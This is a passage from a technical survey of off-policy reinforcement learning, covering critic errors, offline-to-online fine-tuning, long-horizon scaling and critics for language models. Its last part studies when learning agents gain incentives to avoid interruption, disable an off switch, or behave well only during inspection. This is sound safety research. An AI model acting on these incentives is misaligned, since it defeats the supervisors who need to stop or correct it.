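The first two rows both involve added randomness, but only random moves by the agent put new actions into the data. A higher ε can also make the active agent play worse, which may account for part of the narrower gap.

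The results for self-generated data fit the asymmetry between high and low estimates. A passive agent that generates a tenth of its training data can try the actions it overrates. A few low returns are enough to lower an estimate, so the agent doesn't need to replace most of the data. The last row is also consistent with this asymmetry, since there the passive network learns a value even for actions that no agent took.

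Variety of data also mattered more than quantity. Training on a fixed buffer of one million transitions from many versions of an agent led to a slower collapse than training on an endless stream of play from one frozen version. In small control tasks, the gap between the active and passive agents was smaller with wider networks and tended to be larger with deeper ones.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data unless something strongly restrains the network. Their experiments used ordinary online algorithms without offline remedies such as conservative Q-learning. The results show why such remedies are necessary, but they don't show that the remedies fail.

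### When fresh data do not correct the critic

If each episode consists of one decision, the agent can learn what an action is worth by trying it. In a longer episode, trying the action gives the agent only the reward and the next state, and the rest of the training target is the critic's own estimate of the value from that state onward. Kumar, Gupta and Levine show that an agent can then keep visiting a state without correcting its value estimate there, or can even make the estimate worse.

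One example is a tree with one starting state, two states below it and four at the bottom, which hold the rewards. Every trip begins at the start and ends at one of the four bottom states. The start's value is therefore updated most often, but its targets depend on the values of lower states, which are updated less often. With a table that stores each state's value separately, the bottom values would eventually become correct, and then so would the values above them. But a network that treats some of the states as similar can make a correct bottom value wrong when it fits a wrong target higher up.

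Kumar and colleagues separated this problem from a lack of data by using small problems with known true values and giving the network every possible transition. They varied only the weight of each transition in training, to imitate data from either the latest policy or a replay buffer. When the weights imitated the latest policy's data, the average error fell quickly but then stayed well above zero, although the network could represent the true values. When they imitated a replay buffer, the error sometimes jumped and the policy got worse, even after the policy had become nearly optimal.

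They also proved that this kind of learning can be slow. For a family of problems with $2^H$ states, the number of fitting rounds grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^{-H}$, even if the features can represent the optimal values almost exactly. At a discount factor of 0.9, $\gamma^{-H}$ is only 8 for $H = 20$, but about 38,000 for $H = 100$. The theorem therefore matters mainly for very long chains of decisions, and the experiments are better evidence of trouble in chains of ordinary length.

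Their remedy, DisCor, gives less weight to transitions with unreliable targets. A second network estimates the error $\Delta$ of each action's value, and a transition's weight is proportional to

$$e^{-\gamma\,\Delta(s',a')/\tau}$$

where $a'$ is the next action in the target and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights fall. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 1$, a next value with an estimated error of 2 reduces the weight to about a sixth. Learning thus starts where the targets are good and spreads to earlier states.

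On ten robot-arm tasks learned together, DisCor, a modified version of SAC, had a 50% higher success rate than SAC. The gain was small on standard walking and running tasks, which SAC already learned well. Favouring transitions with large errors, a common way to speed up learning, did poorly on the robot-arm tasks. A large gap between estimate and target may mean that the target, rather than the estimate, is wrong.

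### Many updates per new observation

Collecting new data takes time and money, so researchers often train the networks many times for each new step in the environment. The data are fixed between steps, and the critic's estimates can become wrong before the agent can test them. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They collected 1,000 random transitions on a simple simulated task, made up to 100,000 updates on them, and only then let SAC continue as usual.

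The value estimates grew enormously, even for the recorded actions. More updates on the initial data led to larger estimates and a longer delay before the agent learned anything. Many agents eventually recovered, but only after unlearning the inflated values.

The estimates were wrong even for the data, whereas ordinary overfitting would have left errors only elsewhere. Hussing and colleagues suspect that overestimates of unfamiliar actions start the estimates' growth and that the training method's momentum, which carries earlier changes forward, accelerates it. When they pulled the actor toward the recorded actions during the initial updates, the estimates still grew, but much less, which supports the first part of the explanation. The evidence on momentum is preliminary.

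Their own remedy changes one line of code. The critic computes its estimate as a weighted sum of features from the layer before, and the new line divides those features by their overall length:

$$Q(s,a) = w \cdot \frac{\phi(s,a)}{\lVert \phi(s,a) \rVert}$$

Here $\phi$ contains the features and $w$ the weights of the last layer. No estimate can then exceed the length of $w$, however extreme the action. After 100,000 initial updates, agents with this change began to learn immediately.

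The change also helped in normal training. On 15 simulated control tasks, Hussing and colleagues got about the same average performance with 8 updates per step as a standard method that used 32 and periodically erased its networks and retrained them from the buffer. But on one hopping task, their method did worse than the standard one until they used a single critic's estimate instead of the smaller of two. They think the pessimism of the usual rule had kept the agent from exploring, and an underestimate persists when the agent doesn't try the action. In some other tasks, a single critic was unstable.

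Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, measured the critic's errors directly on a simulated walking dog. They set aside 5% of the transitions, returned the simulator to those states and had the current policy choose an action. The critic's value estimates were less accurate for these actions than for the actions in the held-out transitions, and it overestimated more as the number of updates per step rose from 1 to 16. This happened even though the agent used two critics and a network designed to prevent divergence. Early overestimates took a long time to fade, despite the steady supply of new data.

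To fix this, Voelcker and colleagues trained a model of the environment and used it to predict the outcomes of the current policy's actions. Replacing 5% of each batch with these predictions was enough for stable learning at 8 updates per step. Similarly, in the tandem result, a tenth of self-generated data helped a lot. Here, though, the feedback comes from the model's predictions, so its accuracy depends on the model's.

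### Why performance drops after offline training

An agent's performance often falls as soon as it moves from offline training to online practice, even though it starts with a reasonable policy and might be expected to correct its remaining errors.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced CQL's drop in performance to value estimates that are too low. Suppose the offline policy's action is worth 0.8, but CQL estimates it at 0.2. Online, the agent tries another action worth 0.4, and that action's estimate rises toward 0.4. Once it passes 0.2, the policy switches to the worse action. In their experiment, performance recovered as the estimates rose to the true scale, so the agent used new data to relearn what it had already learned offline.

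Cal-QL sets a floor under the estimates. CQL pushes down the values of the policy's actions, and Cal-QL replaces that term with

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(Q(s,a),\, V_{\text{data}}(s)\right)\right]$$

where $V_{\text{data}}(s)$ is the value of the behaviour policy, usually taken from the rewards that the recorded trip went on to collect. Once an estimate is below this value, the push stops. With a floor of 0.5, the action worth 0.4 would no longer displace the better one. However, an action worth 0.6 still could, because the floor protects only against actions that are worse than the recorded behaviour.

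Nakamoto and colleagues compared methods on 11 tasks, including mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robot hand. They measured regret, the average shortfall from the best possible score during online training, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1.

| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
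| CQL offline, then SAC | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |

Switching from CQL to SAC removes CQL's caution about unfamiliar actions all at once, and the policies ended up worse than they began. Cal-QL's floor on value estimates mattered most when the data was narrow. In a maze with varied data, CQL's estimates were already above that floor, and CQL and Cal-QL performed about the same.

All four methods kept training on the old data. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that discarding this data made the drop much worse. On a kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and implicit Q-learning fell almost to zero and never recovered. Cal-QL recovered but struggled to improve further.

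Moving from offline to online training can reportedly start a downward spiral. When the agent reaches new states, its targets use the values of actions that offline training rated very low. Those targets lower the estimates for the new data too, and by the time the values recover, the policy has lost what it learned. Keeping the old data prevents this but slows later progress. *ANCHOR* (2026) likewise found that CQL's performance could drop early without the old data, and that keeping CQL's penalty during online training could lower the final success rate.

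Zhou and colleagues proposed a short warm-up in which the offline policy acts unchanged for 5,000 steps, so the buffer contains real results of its actions before training resumes. Training then continues with an ordinary online algorithm that uses ten critics, layer normalisation and no penalty for unfamiliar actions. This approach learned faster and reached higher scores than earlier methods, including those that kept the offline data.

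### What to carry over from offline training

The warm-up is not always enough. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) gave every method 5,000 warm-up steps and filled half of each batch with old data. Performance still dropped sharply after the switch to SAC in three of four tasks for Cal-QL, four of six for implicit Q-learning and five of six for TD3+BC. Larger offline datasets did not prevent the drop, even when they were large enough to learn an optimal policy.

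de Lara and Shkurti suggest that the weights before and after online training are separated by a valley of bad policies. To test this, they blended the two sets of weights in different proportions and ran the resulting policies. In the tasks where performance dropped during training, the blends also did badly. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since training need not follow a straight line between the two sets.

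Their method, SMAC, shapes how the critic's estimates change from one action to the next. It adds a penalty on

$$\left\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - c(s)\,\nabla_a \log p(a \mid s, \text{high return}) \right\rVert^2$$

where $\nabla_a$ is the slope with respect to the action, $p$ is the density of recorded actions from successful trips and $c(s)$ is a learned scale. The estimates then rise toward actions that worked in the data. The straight-line critic from the earlier example sent its search to −1, but with this penalty the slope at −1 would point back toward the data. SAC's best policies have a similar relation between slope and density, so SAC has less to undo when it takes over.

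In all six tasks, SMAC improved without an initial drop under both SAC and TD3. Its regret was 34% to 58% lower than the best alternative's in four tasks, and second or third lowest in the other two. Its offline phase takes about twice as long as Cal-QL's, mainly because SMAC trains a diffusion model to estimate the density.

Other researchers question whether the offline critic is worth keeping. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) compared a pretrained critic with a randomly initialized one on six robot-arm tasks, starting from the same imitating policy. The pretrained critic gave little or no advantage and sometimes slowed learning. It had learned the values of the imitating policy, but online training needs the values of a better policy. Three ways of improving the critic offline failed to close this gap.

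A random critic would be dangerous if the agent could act on any of its estimates, but in these tests the agent chose among the imitating policy's proposals and slightly edited versions of them, which probably limited the harm. Dong and colleagues trained several imitating policies and let each act in the environment to fill the buffer. This raised performance by an average of 26% over ordinary pretraining, presumably because the critic was trained on more actions in each state. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) also starts with a new critic, but first trains it briefly on the offline data so that it doesn't disrupt the policy.

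The imitating policy can also cause problems if it keeps training after the old data are gone. It then copies the agent's own recent actions, which soon become less varied, so the critic gets less useful feedback. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that freezing the imitating policy substantially improved three algorithms across seven groups of OGBench tasks.

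A good critic still seems to help when the task is hard. Swerdlow and colleagues tested their generative critic on six OGBench tasks. Average success rose from 67.1% after offline training to 98.9% after online training. With an ordinary critic and the same kind of policy, the average rose from 45.4% to 88.7%, but two of eight runs collapsed on a button puzzle. A method that used the old data without offline training succeeded almost every time on three tasks and almost never on the other three.

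Even a temporary drop in performance can matter for a robot or a patient. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that half of its 24 runs returned to their starting level within about 12,000 online steps, and all did within 38,000. It suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback in the meantime, or delaying large updates.

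## Do more data and computing power remove these errors?

More data can fill gaps in coverage and average out noise, and a larger network can fit its targets more closely. Both help on short tasks, but on very long ones, standard methods have stopped improving far short of success, even with a thousand times the usual amount of data.

In the 2025 essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park blames bootstrapping. The critic's targets are somewhat wrong because they are computed from its own estimates, and the error can grow with every backup, the step that passes value from a later state to an earlier one. A network trained to predict the next word of a text doesn't have this problem, because its targets are the actual words.

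A low discount factor would limit how much the errors accumulate, but it is unsuitable for long tasks. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.004% of its size, so it barely affects what the agent learns. At 0.999 it counts for 37%, but an excess of 0.1 per backup accumulates to 99.9, compared with 9.9 at 0.99. Park thinks this accumulation is the main reason people almost never use discount factors above 0.999.

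### A billion transitions

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument on four of the hardest tasks in OGBench. In three of them, a robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes or solve one of two large button puzzles. In the fourth, a humanoid had to cross a giant maze. Scripted policies generated up to a billion transitions per task by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or wandering through the maze.

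The researchers removed as many other difficulties as they could. They gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and left out test goals unlike anything in the data. To check coverage, they used the same scripts on versions with fewer objects, where the data were good enough for nearly perfect performance.

None of four standard methods solved all the tasks. Two of them, implicit Q-learning and SAC with an imitation penalty, bootstrap one step at a time. The other two were plain imitation and contrastive reinforcement learning. All four failed completely with eight cubes, and their success rates on the other tasks often levelled off early. The contrastive method did much better than the rest in the giant maze. It learns values without bootstrapping, so this result fits the explanation.

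A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, took eight days to train. It helped on some tasks but solved none of the hardest ones, and sometimes it did worse. Changing the network design, learning rate, batch size or number of critics did not help consistently either. Park and colleagues acknowledge that an even larger network with a lower learning rate might work, but they lacked the resources to try one.

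An agent could fail a hard task for many reasons, so they also built a simpler one, a combination lock. The lock is a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. The data covered the states and actions evenly, so missing actions can't explain any failure.

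As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, DQN's performance fell faster with ordinary one-step targets than with a version that bootstrapped once every 64 steps. Both versions fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks and slower learning made little difference. This is the clearest evidence that errors can accumulate over a long task even when coverage is good.

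### Multi-step returns

Shortening the chain of backups was the only change that helped throughout Park and colleagues' experiments. The simplest way is to add up several recorded rewards before using the critic's estimate:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n}, a')$$

This target is an $n$-step return. A task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 backups with one-step targets and 100 with $n = 10$. If each backup still adds an excess of 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the error settles at about 0.95 with $n = 10$, compared with 9.9 with one-step targets.

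However, multi-step returns are biased towards the behaviour policy, because the rewards after the first step depend on the actions that policy took. On the older delivery robot's log, where most trips went to the side door, the two-step return for turning left averages 3.88, the same as the Sarsa estimate, instead of the correct 5.5.

Weighting each stretch by its relative probability under the two policies can correct the bias, but the weights for long stretches vary enormously. Many such corrections also need the probability of each action, which is inconvenient to compute for flow and diffusion policies.

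### Action chunks

A critic can instead estimate the value of a whole sequence of actions, called a chunk. "Left, then dock" gets a value of 5.5 and "left, then side door" gets 3.7. The rewards inside the chunk now come from the actions being evaluated, so the off-policy bias disappears. Chunks of ten actions again reduce 1,000 backups to 100.

However, the agent has to commit to the whole chunk before seeing what happens. Suppose the dock is occupied half the time, making it worth nothing, and the robot can see whether it is occupied only from the corridor. A robot that looks before choosing gets 5 or 3 with equal chance, so turning left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. A robot that commits at the junction averages 3.25 from "left, then dock" and 3.7 from "left, then side door", so it would do better to turn right for 4.

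Chunks also make the problem of missing actions worse. With two actions to choose from at each step, there are 1,024 possible ten-step chunks, and a log is likely to lack many of them.

### Hierarchies of policies

In a hierarchy, one policy picks a subgoal, such as a point further along the maze, and another picks the actions that lead there. Values pass from subgoal to subgoal at the upper level and from step to step between two subgoals at the lower level. In *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, Jawaid (2026) adds up the backups at both levels. If each backup adds the same error, the total error on a 1,000-step task is smallest when subgoals are about 32 steps apart, which takes about 63 backups. If the lower policy also acts in chunks of ten actions, the best spacing is 100 steps and the total falls to 20 backups.

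Jawaid offers this simplified model as intuition, not as a guarantee for trained networks. It also leaves out the practical problem of getting the lower policy to reach the subgoals that the upper policy picks.

Park and colleagues designed a hierarchical method, SHARSA, with simple parts. It proposes subgoals by imitating the data, then picks the one that a Sarsa-style critic, trained on multi-step returns, values most highly. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks, though no method mastered all four. SHARSA assumes that the recorded route between two nearby states is close to the best one.

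If the chunk length or the number of steps per return is fixed, a task ten times as long still needs ten times as many backups, so Park regards these remedies as a partial answer.

### Newer ways to handle long tasks

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps one-step targets and uses longer recorded stretches only as limits. If a logged trip turned left, went to the side door and earned 3.7, turning left must be worth at least 3.7. The method penalizes a lower estimate but not an estimate of 5.5, so the older robot's bad habit no longer lowers the estimate. A second penalty limits the values of later actions. If the best action at the junction is worth 5.5 and turning left earned 1, no recorded action in the corridor can be worth more than 5.

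In OGBench's giant humanoid maze, one-step training never succeeded. Multi-step returns reached a success rate of 38.4% with $n = 4$, their best setting, and 6.1% with $n = 64$. The new method reached 75.7% with stretches of 64 steps. Rewards in this maze are −1 or 0, so no true value is positive, yet the one-step estimates diverged in 14 of 15 runs, with averages that passed 900. The new method's estimates stayed in the possible range. When outcomes are random, its limits on the estimates hold only on average, because one lucky trip can set the lower limit too high. The method still matched or beat one-step training when Abraham and colleagues added noise to the robots' actions.

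Song, Park and Lee (2026), in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, train a chunk critic only to guide the agent's own critic. The agent's critic estimates the value of single actions and learns from one-step targets, with a penalty for departing from the chunk critic's values. The agent can therefore still react at every step. On six groups of OGBench manipulation tasks, the method averaged 76% success, compared with 38% for flow Q-learning and 57% for flow Q-learning with chunks. On three navigation groups, it averaged 35%, compared with 49% for flow Q-learning without chunks. Walking robots have to react quickly, and Song and colleagues think the chunk critic was unreliable there and made the agent's own critic less accurate.

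Jawaid's method, which combines a hierarchy with chunks, has the opposite pattern. It averaged 53% success over nine OGBench tasks, compared with 42% for HIQL, an earlier hierarchical method without chunks. It did best at navigation, raising success in the giant humanoid maze from 10% to 33%. On the larger button puzzle, it succeeded 1% of the time, while a non-hierarchical chunking method reached 16%.

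The number of backups can also grow much more slowly than the task. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, split a recorded route at its midpoint, then split each half, and so on down to single steps. They define the value of reaching a goal in $k$ steps as $\gamma^k$, so the value of a route is the product of the values of its halves:

$$V(\text{start}, \text{goal}) = V(\text{start}, \text{midpoint}) \times V(\text{midpoint}, \text{goal})$$

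Halving a 1,000-step route down to single steps takes only ten rounds. The method, DCRL, trains on the short pieces first, so that estimates for long routes build on estimates for short ones that have already improved. In the giant maze, reversing this order cut the success rate from 93% to 18%. The rule doesn't take a maximum, so it has no maximisation bias, but it learns only the length of the recorded route. A second training term joins pieces of different trips to find shorter routes.

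The table gives success rates, in per cent, from Jeon and Lee's comparison. The four-cube task had 100 million transitions and the others had a billion.

| Task | One-step targets | Multi-step targets | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 42 | 93 |
| Smaller button puzzle | 19 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| Larger button puzzle | 13 | 53 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 74 | 37 |
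| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 11 | 49 | 55 | 64 |

Multi-step targets did far better in this maze than in Abraham and colleagues' tests. The two studies differ in their data, policies and training, so the size of the off-policy bias evidently depends on the setup.

The cube tasks take fewer steps than the maze, yet multi-step targets hardly helped on them, and SHARSA beat DCRL on both. Jeon and Lee conclude that something besides length makes these tasks hard. DCRL also assumes that actions have predictable results, because its product rule generally fails when they don't.

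### Where scaling does work

The standard methods that levelled off on the hardest tasks improved with more data when the tasks had fewer objects. Earlier studies also showed that larger models trained on more data can handle more tasks, though not necessarily harder ones.

Oleh Rybkin and colleagues found in 2025 that value-based methods scale predictably on simulated control tasks, so researchers can use small runs to forecast how much data and computation a higher score will need. This contradicts the idea that Q-learning is too erratic to scale at all. The finding is still consistent with the billion-transition results, because a method can improve predictably on tasks of moderate length and fail on much longer ones.

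The benefit of extra computation also depends on how it is used. Increasing the training batch size often helps one-step methods only up to a point and then makes them worse, possibly because the critic overfits to inaccurate targets. Abraham and colleagues reproduced this effect, but found that training on longer stretches of recorded data improved their own method in every setting they tried.

### Why language models mostly use other methods

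Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve mathematics problems, write code and give answers that people prefer. One can treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Most of this training uses policy-gradient methods, which make actions that turned out well more likely and those that turned out badly less likely. In GRPO, a popular example, the model writes several answers to one question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and two of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so every token in a right answer scores 0.75 and every token in a wrong one scores −0.25. The developers use the answers for a few updates and then discard them.

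Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give two main reasons why these methods dominate. Fresh samples are easy to generate, because a language model can restart from any prompt as often as needed, and averaging over many samples provides much of what a critic would. A critic also doubles the memory required, since it is usually another full-sized language model.

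Reusing old data is harder. Existing off-policy methods for language models mostly weight old samples by probability ratios, which can make training unstable. Off-policy critics like SAC's avoid these ratios, but Yang and colleagues found no work that applies them to language models. Training an actor through a huge critic would take too much computing power, and versions of SAC for discrete actions are designed for only a few actions, whereas a language model chooses among 32,000 to 150,000 tokens.

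### The critics that returned in 2026

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, even if the first half was right and the mistake came later. Several groups have therefore brought critics back to judge partial answers.

*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the critic information that the model lacks, such as the correct solution. The critic predicts the final reward from the text so far, and each token's score is the actual reward minus this prediction. In four experiments with a small language model, this critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary one. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where predicting the reward without the solution would require solving much of the puzzle.

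*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that reasons in words before giving a score from 0 to 10. Ordinary critics, which output a number directly, had similar errors at every size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning critic was more accurate at every size and improved with size. A model trained with it averaged 51.90% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.22% for GRPO. This gain is small, and each training round took about 2.1 times as much computation as a round of PPO, a standard policy-gradient method with a critic.

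Like a Q-learning critic, these critics predict future reward and can be wrong about unfamiliar text. But they learn from the final reward that an answer received, so errors do not accumulate through bootstrapped targets. The model also does not search for the token that the critic rates highest.

An overestimate therefore does much less harm than in Q-learning, where overrating one action by 0.3 can make the agent choose it. If Venkatraman and colleagues' critic rates a half-finished answer 0.3 too high, the score of whichever token comes next falls by 0.3. This makes learning noisier, but on average it doesn't favour one token over another.

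### Robots

Fresh samples take far more time and labor to collect on a real robot. Park estimates that collecting as many as a language model uses in this kind of training would take many months, with a person always there to reset the robot. Off-policy learning can reuse each attempt many times, and it has taught a robot dog to walk from scratch in 20 minutes. But walking gives frequent feedback and is a much shorter task than rearranging eight cubes.

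Failed attempts help train an off-policy critic, because dropped objects and missed grasps provide some of the low-value examples that expert demonstrations lack.

Many of the best robot policies already output chunks of actions, a practice that began in imitation learning, so a chunk critic suits them well. But a robot arm that commits to a long chunk can't respond if the object slips. In Jawaid's simulated tests on one manipulation task, performance improved as chunks grew to five actions and fell when they were longer than ten.

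## Does a Q-learner learn to avoid being interrupted or overridden?

A robot that learns in the real world often has a supervisor who can stop it or take over the controls. Each intervention changes the robot's actions and therefore the data it learns from. If stopped runs earn less reward, the robot might learn to avoid the places where people stop it, or to disable its off switch.

In the long run, a tabular Q-learner does not learn to avoid being interrupted or overridden if the supervisor interrupts by replacing the agent's action with another, the agent records the replacement action, and the agent still gets to try every action repeatedly. Replacing actions changes only the behaviour policy, which does not affect Q-learning's final values under these conditions. In practice, any of the three conditions can easily fail.

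### A direct route with a stop

Suppose a robot at a fork can take either of two routes to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, and each step subtracts 1, but choosing a route subtracts nothing. Rewards are not discounted. The direct route takes 5 steps, but a supervisor at its entrance stops half the runs by replacing the action "forward" with "stop", which ends the run with a reward of 0. The other route takes 7 steps and passes a button that disables the stop, so every run on that route reaches the goal.

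An agent that maximises its average total reward takes the detour and disables the stop, because the detour yields 43 and the direct route averages 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 0 = 22.5.

A Q-learning agent has separate entries for "forward" and "stop" at the entrance. It updates "forward" only on runs where it moves forward, so that entry settles at 45, while "stop" settles at 0. The target for the direct route uses the larger entry. The agent therefore compares 45 with 43 and takes the direct route, even though the supervisor keeps stopping it and it earns only 22.5 on average.

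This makes the agent indifferent to the stop, but gives it no reason to protect the stop. If the route past the button took only 4 steps, that route would be worth 46, and the Q-learner would disable the stop because the button was on the way.

### What the agent records

The result changes if the robot records the action it proposed instead of the one it executed. In its log, "forward" then ends the trip with no reward half the time, so the estimated value of "forward" settles at 22.5 and the robot takes the detour. The same happens if the supervisor cuts the power or carries the robot away. The robot's table has no action for that kind of interruption, so Q-learning counts it as an outcome of "forward".

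Some of the remedies from earlier sections also bring the incentive back, even when the robot records its executed actions correctly.

| Method | Value of the direct route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, executed action | 45 | Direct route |
| Q-learning, proposed action | 22.5 | Detour |
| Q-learning with two-step returns | 22.5 | Detour |
| Sarsa, executed next action | 22.5 | Detour |
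| Implicit Q-learning, $\tau = 0.9$ | 40.5 | Detour |

Multi-step returns are biased towards the behaviour policy, which here includes the supervisor. A two-step return from the fork includes whatever happened at the entrance. Implicit Q-learning estimates a value between the average and the best recorded action, so the stops lower its estimate, and it would choose the direct route only with $\tau$ above about 0.956. Conservative Q-learning would also lower the value of "forward", because the stops make that action rarer in the data than in the robot's own policy.

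Recording the executed action is also unusual. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares systems that check a robot's actions and change the unsafe ones. Of 17 general-purpose methods that replace an action or move it to the nearest safe one, only two trained on the executed action alone. Five trained on the proposed action, and six added a penalty whenever the system stepped in. Krasowski and colleagues expect training on the executed action to work better for off-policy methods than for on-policy ones.

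In tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, adding a penalty for triggering the override improved performance. Such a penalty makes sense if the designer wants the robot to avoid dangerous actions, but it also gives the robot a reason to avoid the override.

### What Orseau and Armstrong proved

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it in. The designer wanted the outdoor work done more, but the interruptions give the robot more reason to stay inside.

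Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. In state $s$, the robot executes action $a$ with probability

$$\theta\, I(s)\, \pi_{\text{INT}}(a|s) + (1 - \theta\, I(s))\, \pi(a|s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ is the policy it must follow during an interruption, $I(s)$ is the probability of a call to interrupt the agent in state $s$, and $\theta$ is the probability that the call takes effect. They call an agent safely interruptible if $\pi$ approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions, even as $\theta$ rises to 1.

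They proved that tabular Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it with a small change to its target, which then uses a next action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the one the robot executed. At the entrance to the direct route, the sampled action would nearly always be "forward", whatever the supervisor did.

The proof requires $\theta$ to stay below 1 at every step, so the stop must sometimes fail. If the supervisor stopped every run on the direct route, the robot would never execute "forward" there, and its value estimate for that action would never change. The robot would then always take the detour if the estimate started at 0, and always take the direct route if it started at 100. Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that works, with a failure rate proportional to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. With a constant of 1, about 7% of calls would still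 fail after a million steps and 5% after a billion, which few people would accept in an emergency stop. Their paper leaves open whether $\theta$ can rise faster.

The theorem also describes only the eventual result of learning. Suppose the entry for "forward" starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and all later entries on the route are already correct. The estimate passes 43 after 30 moves forward, which takes about 60 runs on the direct route if the supervisor stops half of them and 3,000 if the supervisor stops 99%. Until then, the robot prefers the detour, so it tries the direct route only when it explores, and it disables the stop on most trips.

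Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic, computable world. Nobody could build this agent, because it is uncomputable, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable reward-seeking agent must resist shutdown. They did not settle whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, are easy to make safely interruptible.

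### Four objectives and their incentives

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study a wider class of overrides. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one more function,

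$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which is the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. This covers supervisors, fixed limits on actions and broken motors. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it run.

An agent can get around such an override in two ways. It can steer towards states where the override has less effect, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. It can also adjust its policy to avoid triggering the override, for example by behaving well during an inspection. They call the incentive to do this an adversarial policy incentive. Which of these incentives an agent has depends on its algorithm's objective.

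| Objective | Example | Next action in the target | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | None, uses total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The highest-valued action | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's policy | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The executed action | Yes | No |

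An evolution strategy tries many variations of a policy and keeps those that earn the most reward, so anything that affects total reward affects the result. The Bellman optimality equation contains the rewards, the transition probabilities and a maximum, but not $P_A$, which describes the override, so its solution is the same with or without an override, however complicated. Virtual Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa, reaches the same solution once its policy becomes greedy.

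Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps, because its target uses executed actions, but it chooses the current action as if nobody could change it. As a result, its objective may have no solution. In one example, action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, action 2 gives −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives 1 and continues. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. Without the override, action 3 has the highest value, so the greedy policy always chooses it. This triggers the override, which lowers the value of action 3 to −0.8, so the greedy policy switches to action 1. The override then ends, and the cycle repeats.

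How an algorithm responds to being overridden depends on whether the effect of the override enters the quantity that the algorithm optimizes. Earlier work had explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by the fact that one is off-policy and the other on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction does not predict the outcome. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, yet they behave differently from Virtual Sarsa and from each other.

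REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, behaves differently from the other four methods. Langlois and Everitt tested all five on a single choice between actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favoured actions the policy was unlikely to choose. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged a reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy gave the worst action a probability of 65%, so the override usually picked a better one, and it averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt did not characterise how REINFORCE behaves under overrides in general.

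### A supervisor who runs a simulation first

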